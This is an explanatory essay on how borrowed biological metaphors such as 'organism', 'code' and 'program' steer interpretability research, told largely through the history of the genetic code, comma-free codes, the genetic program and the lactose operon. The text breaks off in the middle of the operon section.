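# How borrowed biological metaphors steer interpretability research

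## What interpretability studies and how a metaphor can guide research

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic adjustment process, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers. Researchers often describe the trained network as a living thing, or part of one. In this organism framing, they speak of dissecting the network, putting it under a microscope, looking for its circuits or following its development.

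Molecular biologists borrowed in the opposite direction when, in the mid-twentieth century, they began to describe heredity in terms from engineering and communications, such as code, program and information. Historians and philosophers have since worked out in some detail what those terms helped biologists find and what they led biologists to overlook. Their work is relevant to how the organism framing affects the questions interpretability researchers ask, the units and methods they choose, and the claims they make. Hardly anyone has compared the two cases, so many of the parallels between them are inferences rather than published findings.

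### A network, starting from one neuron

In a network, a neuron is one computing unit. It takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs a simple function of the total. One common function leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative total into zero.

For example, a neuron might receive the brightness of two neighbouring points in an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of 2 and −2 and a bias of −0.4. If the left point has brightness 0.9 and the right point 0.2, the total is 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.0. The neuron outputs 1.0, which is its activation for this input. If both points have brightness 0.9, the total is −0.4, and the activation is 0 because the neuron outputs 0 when the total is negative. Swapping the light and dark points also gives 0. So the neuron is active only where brightness drops by more than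 0.2 from left to right.

Training produces the weights. Suppose the right output for the first image was 1.2. The squared error is then 0.2² = 0.04. The training procedure calculates how a slight change in each weight or the bias would affect the error, then shifts each of them a little in the direction that lowers it. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 2.036 and −1.992, the bias becomes −0.36, and the activation rises from 1.0 to about 1.07. Training a real network repeats this process on a huge number of examples, adjusting all the weights together each time. Engineers choose the data, the task and the layout of the network, but not what any given neuron comes to detect, so interpretability researchers have to work that out afterwards.

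The light-to-dark edge that the neuron above detects is a feature. In their survey of the field, *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) use the word for any interpretable property that neurons encode. They formally define a feature as a direction in activation space, or a fixed mixture of several neurons' activations. They need this definition because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers still dispute what the basic unit of a network is.

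A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections that let them carry out a computation. For example, neuron A detects a light-to-dark edge, and neuron B detects a dark-to-light edge one point further along. A third neuron, C, adds the activations of A and B with weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5. Where the image has a thin dark line, A and B are both at 1.0, and C outputs 0.5. Where only one edge is present, the total is negative, so C outputs 0. The three neurons and their connections form a circuit for detecting thin dark lines.

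Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into observation and intervention. In the toy circuit, observation shows that A is active whenever C is. But a fourth neuron, D, with the same inputs and weights as A and no connection to C, would be active on exactly the same images. The researcher has to intervene to tell A and D apart. Forcing A to 0 silences C, while forcing D to 0 doesn't affect C.

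### From DNA to protein

DNA is a long molecule with two strands that wind around each other. Each strand has a series of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds: A, C, G and T. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and cells ordinarily use twenty kinds. The order of the amino acids largely determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape strongly affects what the protein does. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions.

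In the simplest sense, a gene is a stretch of DNA whose order of bases determines the order of amino acids in a protein. The cell copies the stretch into RNA, a similar molecule that has the base U where DNA has T. A large molecular assembly called the ribosome then moves along the RNA three bases at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, specifies either one amino acid or a stop. Four bases in groups of three allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons, so most amino acids have more than one. For example, the RNA sequence AUG AAA UGG UAA gives methionine, lysine, tryptophan and a stop. Changing AAA to AAG leaves the protein the same because both codons specify lysine, but changing it to GAA replaces lysine with glutamic acid.

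Biologists call the first step transcription, the second translation, and the table of 64 codons the genetic code. These terms are so well established that the process is quite hard to describe without them.

In *We are not machines*, the science writer Philip Ball considers the schoolbook account mostly right but a source of serious misconceptions. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the human genome codes for protein. Some of the rest regulates which proteins a cell makes and how much of each. A skin cell and a nerve cell carry nearly the same DNA but differ in what they make from it, so the codon table alone cannot explain how an egg becomes an animal.

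### What an analogy leaves open

The philosopher Mary Hesse gave the standard account of how a comparison can be useful in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains it with a physicist's comparison between gas molecules and billiard balls. The properties the two share are the positive analogy, those they do not share are the negative analogy, and those nobody has yet placed in either group are the neutral analogy. Hesse took the first two terms from John Maynard Keynes, as Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* notes. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces Hesse's simplest case, which asks whether there are humans on the moon. Hesse did not write about artificial networks, but her categories apply to them easily enough, as in the last row here.

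| Comparison | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billiard balls and gas molecules | Both have mass | Only the balls have colour | Do both scatter in the same way? |
| Earth and moon | Both are spherical | Only Earth has an atmosphere | Are there humans on the moon? |
| Brain cells and network neurons | Both combine many inputs, giving some more influence than others | Only brain cells are alive | Do the same kinds of unit appear in every separately trained network, as they do in different brains? |

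Research questions come from the neutral column because, as Hesse explains in a passage reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, scientists know more about the thing they borrow from than about the thing they are trying to explain. They can therefore ask whether each thing they know about the first has a counterpart in the second. For example, some cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges at one particular angle, so a researcher who thinks of a network as a brain has a reason to look for neurons that do the same. A researcher who instead thinks of the network as a compiled program (a comparison Kowalska and Kwaśnicka credit to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah) will look for variables.

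The neutral column only gives researchers questions, but Hesse did set conditions for arguing from an analogy to an answer. In Bartha's list of them, the two things must share observable properties, causal relations must link the properties in question, and no essential property may fall in the negative column. The analogy between Earth and the moon fails the last condition, because humans need air and the moon has none. Norton doubts that any such rules can separate good analogies from bad ones in advance. Physicists once inferred that heat was a conserved substance because it flows from hot to cold much as a fluid spreads. Their inference met the causal condition but was false. Norton instead treats an analogy as a factual claim that scientists have to test like any other. That seems the safer rule for neural networks, where tests are easy to run.

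Over a longer period, an analogy can shape a whole programme of research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of spectral lines, the sharply defined colours of light that a hot gas emits. For years some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks. They searched the spectra for harmonics, which are whole-number multiples of one basic frequency, and found some. In 1871 George Johnstone Stoney noticed that three of hydrogen's visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, and concluded that they were the 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics of a single vibration. The ratio is correct, but it follows from a different law, in which the frequencies are proportional to 1/4 − 1/n² for whole numbers n. On Stoney's scale a fourth visible line falls at 30.24, which is not a whole number, so it is not a harmonic.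 The entry warns of a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because researchers keep producing data that fit it.

### Keller and Boyd on scientific metaphor

Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, takes up this worry in *Cognitive functions of metaphor in the natural sciences* (2015), asking how our knowledge would differ if scientists had started from another comparison. She argues that the central metaphors of genetics contributed greatly to the field's successes but also encouraged geneticists to neglect how embryos organise themselves and regulate their genes.

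Her explanation is partly about attention. A new metaphor is obviously false, and the tension between likeness and unlikeness makes people think. With repetition the tension disappears, and scientists stop noticing the metaphor but still see their subject through it. Her explanation is also about vagueness, which Keller regards as useful. In 1889 the botanist Hugo de Vries wanted a unit of heredity that would be to biology what the atom was to chemistry, and that could also impress its character on the cell. Nobody knew what could do both. The word "gene", which Wilhelm Johannsen introduced in 1909, covered both roles, so geneticists could get on with the questions they were able to answer.

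Keller later came to think that loose wording can also protect an old view. In biology, "code" has an exact sense, the translation of base sequences into amino acid sequences, and a more hopeful one, in which DNA encodes the whole organism. When writers switch between the two, success with the first makes the second look settled. Any field whose key term has both kinds of meaning runs the same risk, and "feature" in interpretability is an obvious candidate.

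Some of her evidence is concrete. In 1990 Bernard Davis of Harvard Medical School objected to sequencing the entire human genome, arguing that researchers would have to plough through a million or more "junk" bases before reaching anything interesting. He was using a description as a reason in an argument about what to fund. Her larger claim about embryology relies on a correlation in the history of the discipline, and we can't test it by rerunning that history with other words.

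The philosopher Richard Boyd (1993) makes a stronger claim for metaphor in *Metaphor and theory change*, first published in 1979. He starts from Max Black's argument that a metaphor carries an open-ended set of implications, so no literal sentence can replace it exactly. Boyd holds that, for this reason, some scientific metaphors are part of the theory itself, and he calls them theory-constitutive.

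Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, builds on Boyd's idea to explain what such a metaphor might be for. Scientists who name something they do not yet understand cannot define it. They also cannot just say that the name refers to whatever caused their observations, because oxygen caused the observations that led chemists to talk about phlogiston, and "phlogiston" does not refer to oxygen. A metaphor supplies a rough description in the meantime. The term refers to whatever later research finds that roughly fits what the metaphor implies, or to nothing if research finds no such thing. Cummiskey acknowledges that this argument differs from Boyd's and is unsure whether Boyd would welcome the result.

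The philosopher Susan Haack disagrees with the stronger claim and calls metaphor useful but not essential to scientific work. That looks right for finished science, since a biochemist can now write out the codon table without using the word "code". Boyd's thesis is more plausible for the period before anyone can write out the table, and interpretability is still in that period in its study of features.

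### What it means for a metaphor to steer research

A metaphor steers research when it leads researchers to study different things, use different methods or make different claims than they would have with another description. It is much harder to show that biological words had this effect than to show that a paper is full of them.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2020), in *Imaginative Frames for Scientific Inquiry*, describes how the effect could come about. In her account, a metaphor divides the subject into kinds, makes some properties more noticeable than others, and leads people to treat certain properties as explaining the rest. This can happen without anyone asserting or believing the metaphor. Ball adds that scientists know how to test a theory but have no comparable routine for testing a metaphor.

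Metaphors steer research in six recurring ways in genetics and interpretability. A metaphor can pose a problem, as "code" did when biologists asked how four bases could specify twenty amino acids. It can locate a cause, as talk of a program in the DNA places control there rather than in the rest of the egg. It can supply a unit, such as the neuron. It can recommend a method; picturing a network as a brain, for example, suggests damaging a part to see what fails. It can justify generalising from one case to others, as biologists do with a model organism such as the fruit fly. And it can supply words for results, such as "circuit" where a mathematician would say "subgraph". The first three come fairly directly from Camp's account, and the others extend it. Supplying words is the weakest influence, because researchers might have run the same experiment whatever they called the result.

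### Which way the words travelled

Keller traces "code" to telegraphy and cryptography, and "program" to computers. In both cases biologists described something that had evolved in terms of something people had built. proto.life's *Rethinking the Biology-as-Machine Metaphor* (2021) recalls the same habit in a textbook, popular in California through the 1990s and 2000s, that captioned a picture of interlocking gears "Cells are microscopic machines" without telling pupils that this was a metaphor. Biologists still argue about the machine metaphor. Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* notes a growing number of papers against the machine view, and attributes the disagreement partly to the belief that there is one objective answer to what a thing is.

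Interpretability researchers take the organism as the source and the machine as the target, which fits Hesse's scheme poorly. Her neutral column works because scientists understand the source better than the target. Engineers understood telegraph codes completely, but nobody understands a brain that well. A researcher with access to a network can read every weight, record every activation and run the same input a thousand times, so the network's parts are better known than the brain's. Biology mostly offers experience with complicated systems that no one designed, which is much less definite than a list of known properties.

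Biology, engineering and the study of the mind have also borrowed from one another. "Neuron" has meant a nerve cell since 1891. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple logical devices, and the engineers who later built networks from such devices kept the name. "Circuit" went from electrical engineering into neuroscience, and interpretability researchers now apply it to software. Finley (2025) argues in *Embodied Cognition and the Grip of Computational Metaphors* that computational metaphors influence both theories of cognition and the way people judge those theories. Some of the reported resemblance between networks and brains may therefore come from earlier borrowing, because the designers of networks started from a simplified nerve cell and neuroscientists had already described the brain in the language of electrical engineers.

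## The genetic code: a metaphor that set a problem

The idea that heredity involves a code is about ten years older than the question of how DNA specifies proteins. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger, in *What is Life?* (1944), wrote that the chromosomes contain "in some kind of code-script" the entire pattern of an organism's development and adult functioning. He meant that an all-seeing mind could tell from the chromosomes of a fertilised egg whether the egg would grow into a speckled hen, a maize plant or a woman, and his idea of the code did not involve amino acids.

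Schrödinger wanted to know how a speck as small as a cell nucleus could hold such an elaborate plan, and he illustrated the answer with Morse code. Dots and dashes in groups of up to four give 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 different signals. Five signs in groups of up to 25 give more than 370 quadrillion. A molecule built from a few kinds of parts in an irregular order could therefore easily hold the plan. The analogy is sound on this point, because counting the possible arrangements works the same way for atoms as for dots and dashes.

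Schrödinger immediately added that "code-script" was too narrow a term, since the chromosomes also carry out the development they specify. He called them "architect's plan and builder's craft" in one. The biologist Sydney Brenner, who later worked on the genetic code, thought this was a mistake. In a 1994 interview, Web of Stories' *Schrödinger's belief in calculating an organism from chromosomes*, he explained that chromosomes hold a description of the means of carrying out the plan, but not the means themselves. The idea of a plan for a whole organism later became the idea of a genetic program.

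Many founders of molecular biology read the book. *What Is Life? Revisited* (Nicholson, 2025) collects their tributes, including those of James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff remembered the effect of the word itself: "The cryptographer hidden in every soul was intrigued."

### Four letters and twenty

In Watson and Crick's double helix, the bases can follow one another in any order along a strand. George Gamow, a cosmologist, saw a puzzle in this, and in October 1953 he wrote to the chemist Linus Pauling that he had been trying to work out how a long number written using only four different digits could determine a word in a twenty-letter alphabet. Stegmann (2015), in *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered*, traces the puzzle through the letters, notebooks and papers of the next five years. By 1957 Crick was calling it the coding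 problem: how can a sequence of four things determine a sequence of twenty things?

To treat the problem as a code, Gamow and Crick had to assume that only the order of the bases matters, not the molecule's three-dimensional shape. Some biochemists at the time thought instead that a separate enzyme joins each kind of amino acid to the next, without a template. Crick also said that the coding problem was not essentially concerned with the chemical steps, or even with whether the template was DNA or RNA. Leaving out these details meant that physicists could work on the problem on paper.

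More than twenty amino acids occur in nature, though the others are rarer. According to *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, Gamow had little basis for assuming that DNA encoded exactly twenty, and his first list included some of the rare ones and left out some that belonged. Crick recalled in his Nobel lecture, reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?*, that he and Watson drew up their own list in reply to Gamow's letter. Chemists could study proteins for years without a definitive list of amino acids, but treating the problem as a cipher required one, because solving a cipher requires knowing its alphabet. The list is probably the clearest case in this episode of the metaphor changing what scientists did.

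Gamow published his own solution in 1954, proposing that the double helix has diamond-shaped holes along it, each with a base at every corner, and that each kind of amino acid fits one kind of hole. The bases at the two side corners are partners from opposite strands, so they are either A with T or G with C, which gives two possibilities if left and right don't matter. The top and bottom corners can each hold any of the four bases. If it doesn't matter which is on top, there are ten combinations, four with the same base twice and six with different bases. Combining these with the two side pairs gives twenty kinds of hole. Brenner recalled in *Overlapping triplet code* that people thought "the magic number had been reached".

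In this scheme three bases determine each amino acid, and neighbouring triplets share two bases, so the sequence ABCD contains the triplets ABC and BCD. Crick soon showed that Gamow's assignments of triplets to amino acids could not produce the protein sequences already known. But a defender of the scheme could always propose other assignments, and there were far too many to check. A computer specialist worked out that a machine a million times more powerful than any in existence would have needed all the time since the last days of Rome to complete the search.

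Brenner found a shortcut, which he explains in the Web of Stories interview. If triplets overlap by two, four bases determine two neighbouring amino acids. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 sequences of four bases, but 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs of amino acids, so under any code of this type at least 144 pairs could never occur. In 1954 biochemists had too few sequences to show that every pair does occur, and Brenner had to argue statistically that the missing pairs were absent by chance.

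In 1957 Brenner published a proof that got more out of the same kind of data by counting each amino acid's neighbours. In an overlapping code, only four triplets can follow any given triplet, because two of the three bases are already fixed. An amino acid that biochemists had seen with seventeen different successors would therefore need at least five triplets. Brenner added up the minimum for every amino acid, and the total exceeded the 64 possible triplets.

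This was a success for the coding approach. Treating protein synthesis as a mapping between two alphabets let Brenner rule out a very large class of mechanisms without knowing anything about their chemistry.

### The comma-free code

If the triplets don't overlap, the cell needs a way to identify where each one begins. A chain of bases has no equivalent of the spaces and commas in written English. In May 1956, Crick, Griffith and Orgel circulated an ingenious solution in *Comma-less Codes* to a small club of scientists interested in the problem, and they published it the following year.

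They considered two solutions. The cell might start at one end of the chain and fill the positions strictly in order. Or perhaps only some triplets correspond to an amino acid, and a triplet read from the wrong starting point is never one of them. They had no evidence for or against the first idea, which turned out to be right, so they set it aside and developed the second.

In what follows, a "word" is a triplet that corresponds to an amino acid. The proof that there can be at most twenty words is short.

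1. There are 64 triplets. The four repeats, AAA, CCC, GGG and UUU, cannot be words. If AAA were one, a protein with that amino acid twice in a row would need the sequence AAAAAA, and a cell could find AAA in it at the wrong position. This leaves 60.
2. The 60 fall into twenty groups of three, in which each member is a rotation of the others. ACG, CGA and GAC form one such group.
3. At most one member of each group can be a word. If ACG is a word, the sequence ACGACG has to be possible, and it contains CGA and GAC at the wrong positions.

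This only shows that there can't be more than twenty words, so Crick and his colleagues also had to find a set of twenty that works. One of their sets can be described by ranking the bases alphabetically, from A (lowest) through C and G to U (highest). A triplet is a word if its second base ranks higher than its first and its third ranks no higher than its second. Two such words have C in the middle, six have G and twelve have U, which makes twenty. When any two words sit side by side, such as ACC and AUG, the triplet that starts one base late (CCA) can't be a word because its second base never ranks higher than its first. The triplet that starts two bases late (CAU) can't be one either, because its third base always ranks higher than its second, so the sequence gives words only when read from the right starting point.

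The scheme was attractive because it derived the number of amino acids, twenty, from a few lines of reasoning about what a readable message requires. Until then, the number had been an unexplained fact about chemistry. Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong* describes how people concluded that nature used only twenty amino acids because a larger number was mathematically impossible. The scheme also gave the other 44 triplets a purpose, since their lack of meaning prevented misreading.

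But the match with twenty was poor evidence. Gamow's diamonds had also produced twenty, by a different route. So did a later proposal by Gamow and Martynas Yčas, in which the triplets don't overlap and the order of the bases within a triplet doesn't matter. That gives four kinds of triplet with one base three times, twelve with one base twice and four with three different bases, for a total of twenty. These schemes contradict one another, so at most one of them could have been correct. The theorists were also looking for twenty. Crick and his colleagues announced in their note that they would "derive the magic number, twenty, by a novel argument". Because the schemes were built to produce that number, producing it gave them little support.

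Crick and colleagues don't seem to have been fooled. On the title page they put a warning from Francis Bacon that nature is far subtler than argument. They ended by saying that the result might have some biological importance, "but in any case it makes a nice problem". They counted 288 codes of this kind and had no way to choose among them. In 1959 Crick complained that the coding problem had entered a "confused phase".

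### The experiments of 1961

Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, at the National Institutes of Health, were not part of Crick's circle. According to a New York Review of Books review of Matthew Cobb's history *Life's Greatest Secret*, Nirenberg was so little known that in 1961 a conference on the genetic code turned down his application. The two men made an artificial RNA whose only base was U and added it to the contents of broken cells in a test tube. The resulting protein was a chain made only of phenylalanine.

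UUU cannot be a word in any comma-free code, so the result ruled out all 288. Nobody had yet established the length of a word, but a run of four or five U's is ambiguous in the same way as a run of three, so it is excluded too.

In the same year, Crick, Leslie Barnett, Brenner and Richard Watts-Tobin worked out how cells read the message, more than a decade before anyone could sequence DNA. Losick (2025) explains in *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology* that they used a gene called rIIB in a virus that attacks bacteria. The virus cannot grow on one strain of bacteria if this gene is broken, so a researcher can spot even a very rare repair. They broke the gene with proflavin, a flat molecule that slips between the DNA bases and causes insertions and deletions.

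They guessed that their first mutation was an insertion and called it a plus. They called the mutations that cancelled it minuses. A gene with a plus and a nearby minus worked. A gene with two pluses or two minuses did not, but a gene with three pluses or three minuses did.

A sentence of three-letter words shows why. Take THE OLD MAN SAW HIS DOG and put an X after the first word. Someone who keeps reading in threes gets THE XOL DMA NSA WHI SDO, and everything after THE is nonsense. Then also removing the D from OLD gives THE XOL MAN SAW HIS DOG, with only one word spoiled. Inserting three X's close together in the original sentence gives THE XOX LXD MAN SAW HIS DOG, which also recovers. The beginning of the rIIB gene can tolerate a few wrong amino acids, so a short spoiled stretch does no serious harm there. This explanation requires the cell to read in threes from a fixed starting point,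 a possibility Crick and his colleagues had set aside in 1956. With a comma-free code, the cell should have returned to the correct triplets after a single insertion.

The evidence for triplets was a little weaker than its reputation suggests. In 1987 Larry Gold and his colleagues sequenced several of the mutants. Losick points out that one of the minus mutants, FC1, turned out to have gained two bases rather than lost one. In a triplet code, either change shifts the reading of everything that follows in the same way, so the result still fit the theory. But Crick's group had combined FC1 with two single deletions in a triple mutant. Its net change was zero (+2 − 1 − 1), so the gene would have worked with words of three, four or five bases. The better evidence was a double mutant that combined FC1 with a single insertion, because the gene worked with a net gain of three bases (+2 + 1). Nobody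 has found the first plus mutant, FC0, to sequence it. Brenner himself called the argument a "house of cards", in which every part had to be right for any of it to stand.

Biochemists spent the next five years working through the other triplets, and by 1966 Nirenberg and Philip Leder had completed the table (Valášek, Lukeš and Paris, 2023, *Stops making sense*). It matched none of the theorists' schemes. Of the triplets, 61 specify amino acids and three (UAA, UAG and UGA) end the chain. Only methionine and tryptophan have a single triplet each.

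### A good question and a wrong guess about the answer

The code metaphor had led biologists to expect a finite table that relates short groups of bases to amino acids, with the order of the bases determining the amino acid. They were right about all of this, and had expected most of it before they had any chemical evidence. Without the metaphor, they would have had a harder time designing the experiments of 1961. Putting RNA made only of U bases in a test tube makes sense only if you already suspect that the sequence of an RNA determines the sequence of a protein.

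They mistakenly expected the table to be a clever design that somebody clever enough could deduce. The mathematician Solomon Golomb, who worked on comma-free codes, later summed up the attitude of the period as asking how nature would have done it "if she were as clever as I". *Ode to the Code* (Hayes, 2004), which reports the remark, adds that many early guesses rested on the assumption that the code would pack in as much information as possible. Economy matters to human codemakers but apparently not to most organisms, at least in this respect. In the early 1960s, some mathematicians wondered in print how much of the solution they would find before the experimentalists did. Cobb's answer is "not one single part of it". Schrödinger had already predicted in 1944 that the details would come from biochemistry, not physics.

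Crick explained the failure by proposing that the table is a "frozen accident". Early in the history of life the assignments could still change, but once an organism depends on thousands of proteins, changing one entry in the table alters nearly all of them, and the organism dies. If so, reasoning about good design could not have revealed the assignments.

That may attribute too much to accident. Researchers have since tested the table by keeping its blocks of synonymous triplets, shuffling the amino acids among the blocks, and measuring how much damage a change of one base does on average. In 1991 David Haig and Laurence Hurst tried 10,000 shuffled codes. When they judged damage by how differently the old and new amino acids behave towards water, only two of the 10,000 did better than the real code. When they judged it by electric charge, 56 per cent did better. A later study with a million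 codes and more realistic error rates found just one that beat the real code on the first measure. So the table may well be good at limiting the harm from errors. But the theorists of the 1950s had optimised for a different goal, and Hayes notes the obvious objection that later researchers could choose their measure after seeing the table.

Interpretability researchers face a similar temptation, although no source here draws the parallel. Training pushes a network towards lower error, so it is reasonable to ask what an efficient network would do and then look for that. But an elegant answer is still a guess, and it may assume the wrong objective. Researchers can at least test such a guess sooner on a network than biologists could test theirs, since seven years passed between the diamond code and the decoding of the first triplet.

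The metaphor also left things out. Because Crick treated coding as a formal problem, its solutions didn't have to explain how a cell finds the start of a gene. The table lists some triplets as equivalent and doesn't show that a cell can treat them differently. If the molecule that matches a particular triplet is scarce, the cell makes the protein more slowly, which can affect how the chain folds.

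### Kay, Cobb and Godfrey-Smith on the word "code"

The historian Lily Kay made the best-known case against the metaphor in *Who Wrote the Book of Life?* (2000). Kay argued that biologists might easily have used other words, and that they chose "code" largely because of wartime codebreaking, the new information technology that followed it, and the military connections of people such as Gamow. According to Stanford University Press's summary of the book, Kay accepted that the images of code and text had been necessary and productive, but argued that people came to take them literally, although technically the genetic code is not a code and DNA is not a language. In a 2002 review of the book, Uddin stresses a further claim, that the images went on to shape which experiments biologists thought they should do.

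Golomb also reviewed the book, in American Scientist's *Who Wrote the Book of Life?* (2001), and disagreed with nearly all of this. He was hardly neutral, but he had first-hand knowledge of the events. He thought that information theory had influenced the rhetoric of molecular biology but not its substance, since none of its founders' theorems ever played a part. He wrote that Leonhard Euler could have done his own work on comma-free codes in the eighteenth century. Kay had also connected that work with a military-funded laboratory. Golomb replied that two of the three mathematicians did have jobs there, but that the request had gone to Caltech's mathematics department and had nothing to do with the laboratory. He also addressed the word itself, noting that people had spoken of deciphering Egyptian hieroglyphs since the 1820s without supposing that the scribes were hiding anything.

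Stegmann reports that Crick, Gamow and their colleagues used "code" more or less interchangeably with "scheme", "assignment" and "correspondence". All four words referred to a rough sketch of a physical mechanism that did not involve meaning. This seems to weaken the claim that the label steered the research. But the claim gets some support from Stegmann's view that "code" was the best available word because, unlike "correspondence", it implies that one sequence can be produced from another.

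The label "code" probably mattered less than the way Gamow had posed the problem. If everyone had written "scheme" instead, they would still have been mapping four letters onto twenty, and would probably still have been delighted to get exactly twenty. But this doesn't show that the metaphor had no influence, because Gamow posed the problem in terms of digits and alphabets from the start, and nobody can say whether he would have found it without them.

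Kay is more persuasive about people taking the metaphor literally. Turney (2015), in a review of Cobb's *Life's Greatest Secret*, quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who writes that when a willow tree sheds its seeds it is raining instructions, and insists that this is "the plain truth" and not a metaphor. Cobb disagrees. He holds that "code" is a metaphor that both helps and limits understanding, though he is much less critical of it than Kay. Crick used "information" to mean the specification of an amino acid sequence, and in Cobb's account ideas about information were crucial in defining the coding problem. Biologists found the mathematics of information almost useless, but the loose analogies gave them new ways to think.

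The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's position is probably the most useful, because he says where the word applies. In an interview for Closer To Truth's *What is Biological Information?*, he describes the step from gene to protein as a real discovery. A regular process uses something like an alphabet to fix the order of the amino acids, so he thinks "coding" is the right term for that step. He objects to extending it to everything the proteins go on to do in the rest of the organism.

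Godfrey-Smith has also asked what a world without coding would lack. In that world, proteins would be copied directly from other proteins, with each amino acid pairing with its own kind. He doesn't count this as coding, presumably because it involves only one class of molecule and the pairing isn't arbitrary. Stegmann replies that arbitrariness can't be essential, since Gamow's amino acids fitted their holes by shape and everyone still called his scheme a code. This disagreement is about what makes the word apt, and it doesn't affect Godfrey-Smith's limit on its scope.

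In the same programme, Paul Griffiths, another philosopher of biology, compares the genetic code to ships' signal flags to explain the limit. The code can only list amino acids, so it can't specify a leg, just as you can't write a great novel in flags that only mean things like "weigh anchor". Griffiths adds that the gene doesn't determine even that list by itself, because cells can cut up the RNA copy, join the pieces in different ways and change individual bases before they make the protein.

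## The genetic program: a metaphor that located control in DNA

An animal's cells carry nearly the same DNA, so something must determine which genes each cell uses, when, and how much. In 1961, two publications from quite different parts of biology described it as a program.

### Two uses of one word

In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) tried to explain how animals can act for a purpose without a vital force guiding them. His example was a warbler that left Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The days had become shorter, and a cold air mass arrived that day. Mayr called these the proximate causes of the migration. The ultimate causes were that an insect-eater would starve there in winter, and that natural selection had given warblers a disposition to respond to such signals. A screech owl nesting next to the warbler lacked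 this disposition and stayed.

The program connects the two kinds of cause. Selection writes it over many generations, and the individual carries it out, so a bird can behave purposefully in the same unmysterious sense as a programmed computer. Mayr thought some of these programs were quite open, meaning that they leave room for learning. A gosling inherits the ability to learn what to follow, and it will follow whatever moving object it sees first. A young cowbird, by contrast, inherits its recognition of other cowbirds. It grows up in another species' nest but seeks them out as soon as it is independent.

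François Jacob and Jacques Monod, molecular biologists at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, used "program" in a narrower sense. Their June 1961 review covered how bacteria regulate protein synthesis, and the word comes in a speculative paragraph at the end, where they suggest that similar regulation might explain embryos and cancer. The genome, they wrote, contains blueprints for individual proteins and also "a co-ordinated program of protein synthesis and the means to control its execution". Peluffo (2015), in *The “Genetic Program”*, points out that the program here is only the part of the genome that organises the rest. Jacob and Monod may not have had computers in mind. The historian Michel Morange has suggested that they meant a schedule, like the series of steps before a rocket launch. By 1970, though, Jacob was writing that the model came from electronic computers and comparing the genetic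 material of an egg to a magnetic tape.

Neither publication cites the other, and historians had treated them as independent. Peluffo, after searching the archives, thinks a common origin is more likely. Monod lectured at Harvard, where Mayr was a professor, in October 1958. The following summer he dictated a book based on the lectures, in which he separated the immediate origin of proteins from their evolutionary origin, much as Mayr did. Monod and Mayr had mutual friends, including James Watson, whose group worked close to Mayr's office. Mayr also recalled introducing Jacob and Monod to the word "teleonomy", which means purpose that comes from natural selection. Jacob and Monod used the word at a conference in the summer of 1961, months before Mayr's article came out.

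All of this evidence is circumstantial. Monod's assistant spent years completing his archive, and Peluffo found no trace of a meeting in it. The word may already have been in use. In 1991 Mayr wrote to Jacob that he wished for a better history of the concept, since "surely there was something that preceded it".

Mayr's article began as a lecture in February 1961, and a version of the lecture appeared in a book in 1965. The two texts are almost identical, but in several places the book has "program" where the article has "code". Peluffo can't tell whether "program" was Mayr's word in the lecture or a later correction, made once "code" had come to mean the codon table. The argument works equally well with either word, because the idea that mattered to Mayr was stored instructions.

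### The lactose operon

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, if it has an enzyme that splits lactose and a permease, a protein that lets lactose into the cell. Normal *E. coli* make large amounts of these two proteins, and a third, only when lactose or a similar sugar is present. The genes for all three lie side by side on the chromosome.

1. A separate regulatory gene leads the cell to produce a repressor, a molecule that can move around the cell.
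2. When there is no lactose, the repressor attaches to the operator, a short stretch of DNA at one end of the three genes, and stops the cell from copying them into RNA.
3. When lactose arrives, a little gets in, because even a repressed cell makes a few copies of the proteins. The cell turns some of it into an inducer, which attaches to the repressor and inactivates it.
4. With the operator free, the cell copies the three genes into a single messenger RNA, and the ribosomes make the three proteins from it.
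5. The enzyme breaks down the lactose. When the lactose runs out, the repressor attaches to the operator again. The messenger is short-lived, so production soon stops.

The operator and the genes it controls form an operon.

Nobody had isolated a repressor in 1960, but Jacob and Monod inferred that one existed from mutants that make the proteins with or without lactose. *Genetics of the bacterial cell* (Jacob, 1965) describes how they and Arthur Pardee used bacterial mating to put a normal regulatory gene into one of these mutants. Production of the enzyme came to depend on lactose again. If the mutant had been making its own inducer, the cell would have kept producing the enzyme without lactose, so the normal gene had to be making something that blocks the enzyme genes.

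The next step came from thinking of the repressor as a signal, which needs a receiver. If the receiver responds only to that signal, genes must determine its structure, so a mutation should be able to break it. To explain how to tell a broken receiver from a broken transmitter, Jacob imagined a house with two doors. Each door has a radio receiver that keeps it shut while it receives a signal, and two transmitters send the same signal. If one transmitter fails, the other keeps both doors shut. If one receiver fails, only its door opens.

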